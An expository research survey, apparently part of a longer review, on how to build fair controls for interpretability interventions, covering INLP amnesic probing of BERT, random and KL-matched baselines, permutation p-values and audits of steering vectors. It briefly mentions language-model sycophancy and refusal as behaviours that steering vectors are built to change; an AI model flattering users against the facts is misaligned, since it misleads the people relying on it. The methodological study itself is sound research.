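Ranking the six properties by raw drop gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. The raw ranking might therefore reflect only how much of the vector INLP removed, rather than how important each property is. Dependency labels rank first by raw drop but fourth after subtracting the drop from random removal. For coarse part of speech, random removal accounts for only 4.5 points of the 32.2-point drop, so most of the drop depends on which directions INLP removed.

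Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that can be decoded but is apparently not in use. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy and the end with 83 per cent, yet BERT's accuracy at predicting words rises slightly when INLP removes either one. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

They then repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as it is when BERT is trained. Normal accuracy was about 57 per cent. The excess effect was 21.3 points for coarse part of speech, 18.7 for fine part of speech and 8.5 for named-entity type. It was now 0.6 points for phrase starts and 1.1 for phrase ends, and both would count as evidence of use because the decision rule sets no minimum. For dependency labels, INLP and random removal both left an accuracy of 4.67 per cent, so the excess was zero.

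### Does BERT use dependency labels?

Elazar and colleagues conclude from the first experiment that dependency information is important for word prediction. Their rule supports this, since 7.05 is less than 12.31. But the excess of 5.3 points is weak support, and the excess of zero in the masked experiment provides none.

Neither figure is good evidence against use, though, because the test had almost no room to detect an effect. In the first experiment, the random control removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and BERT could predict few words from the remaining 30. In the masked experiment, INLP's count of removed directions was 820 in a space of 768 dimensions, and nothing remained after either removal. The word-prediction layer presumably gives the same output whenever it receives an empty vector, and that output would be right 4.67 per cent of the time. If 4.67 per cent is the floor in both experiments,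 the excess for dependency labels could have been at most 12.31 − 4.67, or about 7.6 points, however much BERT relied on them.

Comparing accuracy earlier in the removal avoids some of this problem. In the masked experiment, Elazar and colleagues also plotted accuracy after every round of INLP and report that it fell consistently more steeply than under random removal. For dependency labels, this difference is more informative than the final score, because in the early rounds accuracy can still fall further in both versions of the network.

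Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reproduced the experiment for dependency labels and for coarse and fine part of speech. With the target word visible, INLP again lowered accuracy more than random removal did for coarse part of speech, with an excess of 17.3 points. For the other two properties, random removal lowered accuracy more. Accuracy for dependency labels was 8.74 per cent after INLP and 4.67 per cent after random removal. For fine part of speech, it was 14.6 per cent after INLP and 4.86 per cent after random removal, an excess of −9.7 points, compared with +44.2 in the original experiment.

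The main reason is that INLP ran for longer. On fine part of speech, it took 17 rounds in the reproduction and 13 in the original, a difference that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to chance factors such as the classifiers' starting weights. The four extra rounds raised the number of directions removed from 585 to 765. The random control had to remove the same number, so it left only 3 dimensions in the reproduction, compared with 183 in the original. The conclusion about whether BERT uses fine part of speech therefore depended on how many rounds INLP happened to run.

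### Equal numbers of directions can disturb a network unequally

The reproduction also found a flaw in the control, which can remove more dimensions than INLP does with the same number of directions. Random directions in a large space almost never overlap completely, so 765 of them remove 765 dimensions, whereas the directions INLP finds can overlap and remove fewer. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured how much each removal reduced the rank of their test data (the number of independent dimensions along which the vectors vary), which was 739 before the intervention. INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels but lowered the rank by only 629, and its 765 directions for fine part of speech lowered it by 617. The random controls used the same numbers of directions and removed nearly everything.

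We can work out how much a random removal should disturb a vector. Each random direction takes away, on average, 1/d of the vector's squared length, where d is the number of dimensions. After removing m of them at right angles to each other, a share of 1 − m/d remains. The cosine between the original vector h and the projected vector h′, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, is then

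cos(h, h′) ≈ √(1 − m/d).

The formula gives a cosine of 0.83 for removing 240 random directions from 768 dimensions, and 0.97 for removing 41. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the same two values. Directions learned from data need not follow this formula. When INLP removed dependency labels, the cosine was 0.31, whereas the matching random removal left it near zero (−0.04). For coarse part of speech, the two cosines were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.83, so that comparison was fair.

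A random control can also be too mild. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested erasure methods that remove fewer directions, including mean projection, which removes one per class. Word-prediction accuracy was 79.49 per cent after removing 41 directions for dependency labels and 93.98 per cent after removing 41 random ones, a difference of 14.5 points with neither accuracy near a floor. But removing the learned directions lowered the cosine to 0.83, while removing the random ones lowered it only to 0.97.

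Their other results include a better-matched control. Removing the 240 random directions used as the control for coarse part of speech also lowered the cosine to 0.83, and left an accuracy of 90.21 per cent. Against that control, removing dependency labels still has an excess of 10.7 points. So Elazar and colleagues were probably right that the directions which carry dependency labels matter for word prediction, although the figures in their final comparison were too close to the floor to establish it. The effect may still come from something else that shares those directions rather than from the labels themselves. When Elazar and colleagues gave the network the removed labels back in the first experiment, accuracy returned to only 73.8 per cent for dependency labels, compared with between 92.7 and 97.3 per cent for the other five properties.

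Removing equal numbers of directions therefore only roughly matches how much the two removals change the representation. A researcher can check the match by reporting the rank and the cosine for both removals, and by comparing accuracy at several stages instead of only at the end.

### One random draw is not enough

The effect of removing a random direction varies with the direction chosen. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) examined how much it varies in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences in each pair differ in a single noun phrase. For example, "A dog is barking" implies "An animal is barking", but "No dog is barking" does not imply "No animal is barking". The right answer depends only on how the two phrases are related in meaning and whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses the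 direction of the inference. Removing either feature should therefore harm the models' performance.

One RoBERTa model (a successor to BERT) classified 79.79 per cent of the pairs correctly. Amnesic removal of the relation between the phrases changed this by 0.06 points, removal of the sentence feature by −0.09, and removal of both by 0.32. Even when Rozanova and colleagues used INLP to remove the right answer itself, accuracy fell by only 1.57 points. Removing small numbers of random directions also had no impact, so the effect of removing the property could not be distinguished from that of the control. The features have only two or three classes each, so INLP removes few directions, and Rozanova and colleagues suspect that these large models store enough redundant copies of the information to do without those directions.

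Rozanova and colleagues therefore reversed the intervention, keeping a few directions and discarding the rest. Depending on the draw, a model with as few as three random directions could perform as well as it did with its full vector, or far worse. They conclude that a single random baseline, such as the one in the original amnesic probing experiments, can lead a researcher to dismiss a relevant feature because of one lucky draw.

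Keeping three directions is the same operation as removing all but three, so this finding applies most directly to heavy removals. When the random control leaves 30 of 768 dimensions, chance could easily account for a good part of a 5.3-point excess. Chance may matter somewhat less for BERT, because predicting one word among thousands from a handful of dimensions is harder than choosing between two or three labels. Random draws seem to agree much better when the removal is moderate. Elazar and colleagues and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues each removed 240 random directions from BERT in the masked setting, and obtained accuracies of 54.55 and 54.29 per cent. This difference of 0.26 points is much too small to explain an excess of more than 20.

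How much the choice of random vector matters also depends on the size of the tested effect. Gao and colleagues, in their study of steering and answer letters, compared each steering vector with five random vectors of the same length. Under the original answer labels, their standardised effect was between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever random vector they subtracted. Under reversed labels, where the average was zero, it ranged from −0.17 to 0.18. If they had used only one random vector, they might have reported a small positive or negative effect.

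### What 5, 20 and 1,000 draws can establish

With many random draws, a researcher can calculate how often arbitrary directions do as much damage as the property's directions. The effects of the draws form a null distribution, the spread of results to expect if there is nothing special about the tested directions. If B is the number of draws and k is the number whose effect is at least as large as the tested one, the p-value is

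p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why 1 is added to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value. If the property's directions are no different from random ones, the tested effect is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places when ranked with the B random effects. The chance that at most k random effects match or beat it is therefore (k + 1)/(B + 1).

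The more obvious formula, k/B, gives p-values that are too small. With 20 draws, it gives 0.05 or less when k is 0 or 1, which happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5 per cent, for meaningless directions. It can also give a p-value of exactly zero, although no finite number of draws can rule out chance entirely.

The number of draws limits the strength of the conclusion, whatever the size of the effect:

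- With 5 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. The result can't reach the conventional 0.05 threshold.
- With 20 draws, the smallest is 1/21, or 0.048. The tested directions have to do more damage than every random set.
- With 1,000 draws, the smallest is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The result stays below 0.05 even if as many as 49 random sets match or beat it.

With a single random draw, the p-value can be no lower than 1/2. So if none of Elazar and colleagues' six properties had mattered, we would still expect about three of them to pass the decision rule. This doesn't undermine their result for coarse part of speech, because the gap is so large compared with the apparent variation between draws. But that argument depends on an assumption about how the effects of random directions are distributed, which the p-value doesn't require.

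Adding more random draws doesn't always increase the test's power. With 19 draws, a result passes at 0.05 if it beats all 19. With 38, it has to beat all 38, because one exception would give a p-value of 2/39, slightly more than 0.05. With 39, it can fail to beat one and still pass. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) analyses this effect. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing a number of draws such as 19, 39 or 999.

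Testing many layers or properties requires more draws, because the threshold for each test has to be stricter. A researcher who tests 32 layers and divides 0.05 by 32 needs at least 639 draws per layer before any result can pass. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, in a set of 1,300 comparisons between probes and predictors that used only the text. They resampled their data 10,000 times for each comparison, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. No difference could have passed the strictest threshold after correction, which was about 0.00004. The paper therefore doesn't interpret the lack of significant results as a lack of differences.

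A low p-value doesn't mean a large effect. If random removals all lower performance by 0.1 to 0.2 points, a removal that lowers it by 0.3 points will have a larger effect than all of them, even though the difference is small. An experiment's report should include both the excess effect and the p-value because they measure different things.

### Random directions can change the behaviour under test

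In some experiments, intervening on a random direction has no systematic effect. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models along a direction associated with declining to answer. Steering along random directions instead did not systematically change either of its measures of abstention. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine between the random directions and the abstention direction was within about 0.02 of zero. The paper concludes that the effect depends on the direction of the steering and not on its size, but it generated the control outputs only once.

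But a near-zero cosine doesn't guarantee a near-zero effect. Jung and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning that it changes the relations between characters. They then steered the model OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct along the probe's direction while it wrote stories, and had another language model label the events. The control was one random vector of the same length, at right angles to the probe's direction. They generated 100 stories per condition at each of six strengths. The table shows the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points, at the two highest strengths.

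| Comparison | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector against no steering | −6.6 | −7.8 |
| Towards social events, against no steering | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Away from social events, against no steering | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Towards social events, against random vector | +23.7 | +33.9 |
| Away from social events, against random vector | −17.8 | −24.9 |

The random vector lowered the share of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for both changes exclude zero. The main result holds after subtracting this effect, since steering still worked in both directions, but the estimated effect sizes change a lot. At strength 16, steering away from social events has a larger effect than steering towards them when compared with no steering, but a smaller effect when compared with the random vector.

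Which baseline is better depends on why the random vector had an effect. Perhaps any strong disturbance makes OLMo write fewer social events, in which case subtracting the change is right. Or this vector may happen to affect something connected with social events, in which case subtracting the change adds an error unrelated to the probe's direction. The 100 stories can't distinguish these explanations because they test only one random vector. Testing more random vectors would help, and so would reversing the sign of this one. The reversed vector should lower the share of social events again if any strong disturbance does so, but should tend to raise it if the original vector was accidentally connected with social events. Jung and colleagues describe their single direction as a limited control.

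*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering at a fixed strength with adjusting the strength to the context. Random directions rarely worked at a fixed strength, but they could steer models effectively when the strength depended on the context. A random control should therefore be tuned in the same way as the tested direction. If a researcher chose the best of ten layers and six strengths for the property's direction, each random direction needs the same search. Otherwise the excess effect will include the benefit of the tuning.

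### What passing the control establishes

If removing the property's directions does more damage than removing nearly all of several hundred random sets of equal dimension, and the removals change the vectors by similar amounts, then the damage depends on which directions are removed, not just how many. The evidence for coarse part of speech in BERT comes close to this standard, even without hundreds of random draws, because two groups found that removing its directions did much more damage than a well-matched control.

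The directions may still matter for a reason other than the property. A random direction contains a little of all the information in the vector, whereas a learned direction may contain a lot of some other information that the network needs. Comparing the two can therefore be badly misleading, as Jung and colleagues' pilot experiment with a second model, Gemma-4-31B-it, shows. At the highest strength, steering Gemma away from social events lowered their share by 26.5 points. The random vector of the same length produced no degenerate stories, so this result would almost certainly have passed a comparison with it. But steering towards social events lowered their share by the same amount, because in both cases every story had collapsed into text with no events in it, which made the share zero.

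Failing the control is also ambiguous. Elazar and colleagues say that there is then no evidence of use, which is more careful than saying that the network doesn't use the property. A property can fail because removing it and removing random directions both destroy everything, as happened with dependency labels in the masked experiment, or because neither removal destroys enough, as happened with the two features in Rozanova and colleagues' experiment.

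## Which controls are harder to pass than random directions?

Intervening on random directions controls for the number of directions or the length of a vector, but a random direction overlaps very little with anything the network encodes. Most directions learned from data could have a larger effect than a random one, whatever property they were learned for. Researchers have therefore built controls that share more with the tested direction, such as its variance, its training examples or how much it changes the network's output on unrelated text.

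### Why a uniformly random direction is easy to beat

In a space of d dimensions, a random direction u is almost at right angles to any direction v fixed in advance. If we rotate the axes so that v is the first one, the cosine between u and v is the first entry of u. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 and all axes are equivalent, so the square of the first entry averages 1/d. The entry itself averages zero because u and −u are equally likely. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

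The residual stream of the language model Qwen3-14B has 5,120 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between a random direction and v should have a standard deviation of 0.014. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured 0.0141 for 320 random directions in that model. Steering along a typical random direction therefore moves the activation about one-seventieth as far along v as steering the same distance along v itself.

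A random direction also accounts for little of the variance in the activations. In a space with d dimensions, the variances along d perpendicular axes add up to the total, so a random direction accounts for 1/d of it on average. Learned directions often account for much more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) trained probes to predict a score for the state of mind expressed in a sentence, from despair to compassion. The probe's direction accounted for 1.63 per cent of the variance in MiniLM, a small model with 384 dimensions, and 4.82 per cent at one layer of Qwen2.5-3B, which has 2,048. A random direction would account for 0.26 and 0.05 per cent on average. Projecting out the learned direction in Qwen therefore removes almost 100 times as much variance as projecting out a random direction would on average.

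### What each control holds fixed

The table lists the main alternatives. Researchers can combine them, for example by drawing directions from the top principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) and scaling them to disturb unrelated text equally.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Distance the activation moves | Any push of this length would do | The network may be much less sensitive to random directions |
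| Directions from the top principal components | A small subspace with high variance | Any high-variance direction would do | The directions may overlap with the tested one |
| Directions drawn with the activations' covariance | The typical pattern of variation | The effect comes from following that pattern | Real activations have structure beyond covariance |
| Directions built from shuffled labels | Examples and method of construction | The examples or the method produce the effect without the labels | The directions may overlap with the tested one |
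| Directions for an unrelated concept | Being a meaningful direction | Any meaningful direction would do | The concept may be absent from the input |
| Features matched for frequency and strength | How often and how strongly the features are active | Removing any equally active features would do | The match may fail on the test inputs |
| Directions scaled to disturb unrelated text equally | Change in output on that text | General disruption of the output | Disturbance on the test inputs may differ |

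Matching vector length makes sense for steering, but it has no effect on projection, because the amount projection removes depends on how far the activation extends along the direction. A fair control for projection has to match that amount, or the variance along the removed directions.

### Matching the covariance

A researcher can draw a direction with the same covariance as the activations by drawing a random amount along each principal component, with the same standard deviation as the activations have along that component. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 components account for half of the variance in equal shares, and the other 990 account for the rest. A uniformly random direction accounts for 0.1 per cent of the variance on average. A direction drawn with the activations' covariance accounts for roughly the sum of the components' squared shares, which is 10 × 0.05² plus a very small remainder,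 or about 2.5 per cent.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion, as it did for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2. SAEs are networks trained to reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Gurnee had found that the reconstruction errors changed the model's output far more than random changes of the same length did, which looked like a serious defect in the method. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared the errors with a better baseline based on the covariance of the activations, and the effect of the errors no longer looked abnormally high.

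A baseline can also be wrong because it partly removes the original activation. In a write-up of the same work, Lee (2024) pointed out that some of Heimersheim's earlier baselines moved an activation x towards another activation y, along y − x. This direction contains −x, so part of the push shrinks x. If x and y have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between y − x and x is −0.71, so half of the push's squared length comes from its component along −x. Lee's improved baseline, a mixture of directions drawn using the covariance, doesn't use the original activation.

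*Interim research report* found that pushing an activation towards another real activation affected the output more than pushing it in a random direction, even when the random directions were adjusted for mean and covariance. A later note in the report says that baseline effects may largely explain the difference.

However, covariance doesn't capture everything about real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features and matched some of the statistical and geometric properties of real ones. Each real activation is surrounded by a plateau, a range in which small changes barely affect the output. The artificial activations lacked these plateaus.

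### Why equal KL divergence is a fairer match than equal length

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a network by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues' auditing protocol, SteerCheck, therefore scales every vector until it produces the same KL divergence from the normal output on prompts unrelated to the behaviour under test.

If we add cv to the activations and c is small, each logit changes by c times some rate that depends on v. Xu's formula, in which KL is about half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes, then gives

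KL ≈ ½c²R(v),

where R(v) is the weighted variance of those rates, averaged over the neutral prompts. Luo and colleagues write R(v) as vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the output distribution is to each direction. The behaviour score s changes by about c(v·g), where g is the gradient of the score, the direction in which it rises fastest.

Matching the length of v fixes c but leaves R(v) free, so the network may receive a large dose from one vector and almost none from another. If we instead fix the KL divergence at κ, then c must equal √(2κ/R(v)), and the effect becomes

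change in s ≈ √(2κ) × (v·g)/√R(v).

The total disturbance is now the same for every vector, and what differs is how much of it goes into the behaviour.

Suppose the tested vector has R = 1 and v·g = 2, and a random vector of the same length has R = 0.01 and v·g = 0.1. With c = 0.447, their effects are 0.89 and 0.045, so the tested vector looks 20 times as effective. But its KL divergence is 0.1, compared with 0.001 for the random vector. To reach the same KL, c must be 4.47 for the random vector, which raises its effect to 0.45, half that of the tested vector.

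The match holds only for the chosen neutral prompts and number of tokens, so a vector could still disturb the test questions more than the neutral ones. The derivation also assumes small changes, and this assumption is least likely to hold for random vectors because they often need a large c.

### The audit of a steering vector in Qwen3-14B

Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They built it by contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the differences between activations for paired answers, one showing the desired behaviour and one showing the opposite. Adding the vector at layer 28 raised the logit difference between the two answers by an average of 4.23 across 128 test items.

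They compared this with three families of 320 vectors each: uniformly random vectors, random vectors within the top eight principal components, and "sign-randomised" vectors, built from the same pairs after reversing each pair's difference with probability one half. They scaled every vector to produce a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, without looking at the vector's effect on behaviour. The p-values in the table include Holm's correction for testing three families, and the significance threshold was 0.01.

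| | Uniformly random | Top eight components | Sign-randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of effects | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
| Vectors that beat 4.23 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Adjusted p-value | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Standard deviation of cosine with tested vector | 0.014 | 0.338 | 0.577 |
| Share with cosine of at least 0.5 | 0% | 7.8% | 25.3% |

The tested vector's average effect passed against the first two families and narrowly failed against the third. The preregistered rule also required the vector to beat each family on the seventh-smallest effect among the 128 items, to check that a good average didn't hide harm to a minority of items. The vector's seventh-smallest effect was −1.50, which failed against all three families. The overall verdict was therefore negative, although nobody had established how large a real effect had to be for the second requirement to detect it.

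The random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, which is 26.5 per cent of the tested vector's effect, so the tested vector exceeded them by 3.11. If effects were proportional to the push, the effects of a vector and its reverse would cancel out and the random average would be near zero. Some of the random vectors' effect must therefore be a generic response to being disturbed.

The generic part of the effect may be smaller for the tested vector. When Luo and colleagues reversed the vector, the score fell by 3.90. The average of 4.23 and −3.90 is about 0.17, which estimates the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the vector's sign. This result is good evidence that the vector does more than disrupt the model.

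Vectors more similar to the tested one also had larger effects. Across all 960 vectors, those with a cosine near zero had 29 per cent of the tested vector's effect on average. The average was 73 per cent at a cosine of about 0.3, 85 per cent at 0.5 and 97 per cent at 0.9. A vector that differs a great deal from the tested one can therefore have most of its effect and easily beat random vectors, so passing the random control doesn't show that the researcher has found the right direction. The three families differ in more than their cosines, so these averages don't isolate the effect of alignment.

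The middle family also suggests where the tested vector, v, lies. For random directions in an eight-dimensional subspace, the mean squared cosine with v is one-eighth of the share of v's squared length inside the subspace. The measured value is 0.338², or 0.114, which implies a share of about 91 per cent. Since v lies mostly within that subspace, random directions from it are a much more relevant comparison than directions drawn uniformly from all 5,120 dimensions.

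### Why shuffled labels can reproduce the tested direction

Reversing the differences at random is meant to destroy the link between the vector and the behaviour, but a quarter of the resulting vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original because researchers rescale the vector afterwards.

Suppose each pair's difference has a component of 0.6 along a shared direction u and 0.8 along its own direction, which is at right angles to u and to the other pairs' directions. With 100 pairs, the ordinary average keeps 0.6 along u, while the individual components shrink to a combined length of 0.08. If we reverse pairs at random, the 100 signs typically add up to about +10 or −10. The average then has a component of about 0.06 along u and 0.08 from the individual directions, so its cosine with u is typically about 0.6 in size. This vector is much shorter than the ordinary average, but scaling it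 up to the required KL divergence restores its strength. Using more pairs doesn't lower this cosine, because both parts shrink at the same rate.

Luo and colleagues derive a general version of this result. The standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|),

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of the average difference, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. A is 0.606 for the audited vector, close to the measured 0.577. In simulations of 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, A predicted the spread well, with a correlation of 0.979. The spread was never below 0.440. All 21 came from two related series of Qwen models, so other models may behave differently.

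The tested vector failed the control because four sign-randomised vectors that were nearly copies of it had larger effects. Their cosines with the tested vector were 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93. Across the sign-randomised vectors, the rank correlation between this cosine and effect was 0.94.

Shuffling labels doesn't always produce such a strict control. Zhao also used directions learned from shuffled scores, but learned them by ridge regression. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the true direction lowered the share of variation in the scores that a new probe could explain from 0.781 to 0.273, while removing the shuffled direction lowered it only to 0.776. The shuffled directions carried much less variance than the true ones, which is plausible because ridge regression gives less weight to high-variance directions than averaging does. So the control was easy to pass. The experiment also measured a probe's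 performance, which shows how concentrated the information is but not whether a model uses it.

### Is the sign-randomised control too strict?

There is a good case that sign randomisation, which flips the sign of each pair's difference at random, is too hard a control to pass. It gets harder as the pairs express one concept more consistently, which is the opposite of what a researcher would want. If all pairs have exactly the same difference, every sign-randomised vector is the tested vector or its reverse. About half the controls then match the tested effect, and the p-value is about 0.5 even if the effect is real.

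Luo and colleagues, however, consider it a valid test of a narrower claim. If the labels were meaningless, each pair could equally well have been reversed, and the tested vector would be another draw from the same family as the controls. It would beat them by chance no more often than the p-value indicates. This argument requires the two orientations of each pair to be exchangeable, but doesn't require the controls to be at right angles to the tested vector. On this view, overlap reduces the test's power to detect a real effect without increasing its rate of false positives.

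Both arguments are sound, and together they make a pass more informative than a failure. A pass shows that the vector's effect depends on the consistent labelling of its pairs, but a failure could mean either that the vector has no specific effect or that the controls contain too much of the same concept to show one. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines with the result, which requires no extra model runs.

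They also tested the comparison's sensitivity, using vectors constructed to have a known cosine with the gradient of the behaviour score. They counted a cosine level as detected if at least three-quarters of its vectors beat the 95th percentile of all three families, with 100 draws per family. Vectors with a cosine of 0.20 were detected and had an average effect of 4.27, but those with a cosine of 0.15 were not, despite an average effect of 3.94. The tested vector's own cosine was 0.154. The comparison could therefore miss vectors designed to affect the behaviour about as directly as the tested vector does, so the tested vector's narrow failure is weak evidence against a specific effect.

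Balancing the signs is one way to make the control less strict. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues gave each block of 16 pairs exactly eight positive and eight negative signs. In the example above, balancing would cancel the shared 0.6 and leave only the individual parts. But it also weakens the justification for the p-value, because the tested vector has only positive signs and so could never be one of the balanced draws.

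### Positive controls and the number of draws

To check that the test can be passed, Luo and colleagues applied the full procedure to four cases chosen in advance. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite towards continuing English text in French, where they expected a clear effect, and towards less toxic text, where they expected a weaker one. They used 512 test items and 999 vectors from each family, with balanced signs for the shuffled family.

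The language vectors passed every part of the test in both models. The detoxification vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. These results show that the procedure can detect an effect, even in the worst-affected items that caused problems in the sycophancy audit, but they don't show that the unbalanced version used in that audit would have detected the same effects. None of the passes remained secure in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a slight departure, by a factor of 1.10, from the assumption that each pair's orientation is a fair coin toss.

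The first version of the audit used too few draws for any vector to pass at 0.01. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three. With 100 draws per family, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, which is 0.030 after correction. The corrected minimum is exactly 0.01 with 299 draws and 3/321, or 0.0093, with 320. A simulation gave a power of 0.887 with 199 draws and 0.947 with 299, against a target of 0.90. It presumably used a less strict criterion than the final test, since 199 draws can't produce a corrected p-value below 0.015.

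With 320 draws, the tested vector had to beat every vector in the first two families to pass. The correction leaves the largest of the three p-values unchanged, so the tested vector could still have passed on the average effect if up to two sign-randomised vectors had matched or beaten it, but four did. More draws would give a more precise estimate of the share of such vectors, but would not remove their overlap with the tested vector.

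### An effect that passes may still have the wrong meaning

In the pairs used to build the sycophancy vector, the desired answer always began with "No" and the undesired one with "Yes". The vector could therefore beat random and high-variance directions by a wide margin just by promoting disagreement. Luo and colleagues tested for this with 64 science facts, each of which the user got wrong once and right once. They tested two models and scored each model's answers in two ways.

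In all four cases, steering raised the score for correcting a user who was wrong. In every case except Qwen scored on complete answer choices, it also lowered the score for agreeing with a user who was right, and the drop was larger than the study allowed. Those three results fit a general tendency to oppose the user better than a tendency to favor correct answers.

The results were different for written replies, which three people rated. In DeepSeek, the share of replies to mistaken users that stated the correct fact rose by 17 percentage points, with no substantial loss when the user was right. In Qwen, it rose by only 1.6 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The average effect also did not carry over reliably to new data. On 1,024 claims from another dataset, the vector moved the logit difference in the expected way in Qwen, but not in DeepSeek or Gemma-3-27B, and accuracy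 did not improve reliably in any of the three models.

### When all the controls average close to zero

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied similar controls much more widely, but with fewer draws. The study steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then fixed them and tested the resulting 109 settings on new questions. The controls for each setting were 20 random vectors of equal length, 20 vectors from shuffled labels and 20 random vectors matched for KL divergence on prompts about the other six behaviours.

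The tested vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 in the intended direction. All three controls averaged between 0.001 and 0.003. Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions, which seems right for the average setting.

The near-zero averages are weak evidence of how strict the controls were, though. A shuffled vector is as likely to point towards the behaviour as away from it, so the average would be close to zero even if many individual vectors had large effects. Raj's measure also counts movement in the intended direction as positive, whether the aim was to increase a behaviour or reduce it. If any disturbance made a model more likely to refuse, that would count as a gain when the aim was more refusal and as a loss when the aim was less, so averaging over both aims could hide the kind of generic effect that Luo and colleagues found.

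The tested vector beat the 97.5th percentile of equal-length random vectors in 96 per cent of settings, of KL-matched random vectors in 84 per cent, and of shuffled vectors in 72.5 per cent. For Llama 3.1, the figure for shuffled vectors was only 53 per cent. This agrees with SteerCheck, where KL-matched random vectors are also harder to beat than equal-length ones, and shuffled vectors are the hardest of the three. Raj describes shuffling as destroying the vector's alignment with the concept, but SteerCheck's geometry suggests that many shuffled vectors kept much of that alignment.

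With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two largest values, so a single strong draw can decide the result. Raj therefore treats these percentages as descriptive. The KL match failed for 18 per cent of the attempted vectors in Mistral, compared with less than 1 per cent in the other models, so the KL comparison is least complete for Mistral.

### Matched features

A control for an intervention on SAE features needs a different kind of match, because removing a rarely active feature changes almost nothing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which Llama-3.3-70B recovers from steering towards an irrelevant topic. For example, the model may discuss body positions when asked about probability, then write that it has made a mistake and return to the question. It recovered in 3.8 per cent of about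 4,900 replies.

The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between replies that matched their prompts and replies that didn't. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the recovery rate to 2.8 per cent. As a control, they zeroed three sets of 26 random features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, using the same prompts and random seeds. The recovery rate was then 4.2 per cent, slightly higher than with no features removed. The excess effect over the matched features is therefore 1.4 percentage points.

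This is reasonable evidence that removing just any 26 active features wouldn't produce the effect. But three random sets are too few to estimate reliably how much the effect varies between sets. If we treat each set as one draw, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4.

The random features may also have matched the 26 targeted features least closely in off-topic text, where the match mattered most. McKenzie and colleagues measured the features' activity on replies without steering, but the experiment used steered replies. In the off-topic parts of replies that later recovered, the 26 features were 4.4 times as active as in replies that didn't recover. If the random features showed no such increase, removing the 26 features took away more activity there than removing the random ones did. Matching activity on the off-topic text would have given a fairer comparison.

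Having a larger effect than matched features doesn't establish what a set of features represents either. About half of the 26 features were more active on relevant text than on irrelevant text, so the set as a whole doesn't simply detect irrelevance. On 20 new prompts, removing only the features that were more active on irrelevant text lowered recovery about as much as removing only the others. McKenzie and colleagues therefore claim only that the set contributes to recovery.

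### Directions for unrelated words

Removing a direction for an unrelated concept tests whether removing any meaningful direction would have the same effect. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used this control with Minerva-7B, an Italian language model. They examined 25 prompts on which the model repeated a falsehood even though the correct word could be read from its intermediate layers. A typical prompt is a question about the population of London, "capital of France".

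They removed the direction associated with the false word from each prompt, at every token and across layers 19 to 29. They compared this with removing a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word, or the direction for the correct word. Two people rated the answers from the false-word and random-direction conditions. For the other two conditions, a search for the correct word gave an upper limit on corrections.

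| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Random | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Correct word | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Removing the false word corrected half of the answers it altered, while neither control corrected any, but the doses were very unequal. If any alteration had the same even chance of correcting an answer, the seven answers altered by the random control would all remain uncorrected with a probability of 1/128, so this control is fairly strong evidence against that explanation. The three answers altered by removing the unrelated word would all remain uncorrected with a probability of 1/8. That control therefore adds little evidence, probably because the unrelated word was barely present in the activations.

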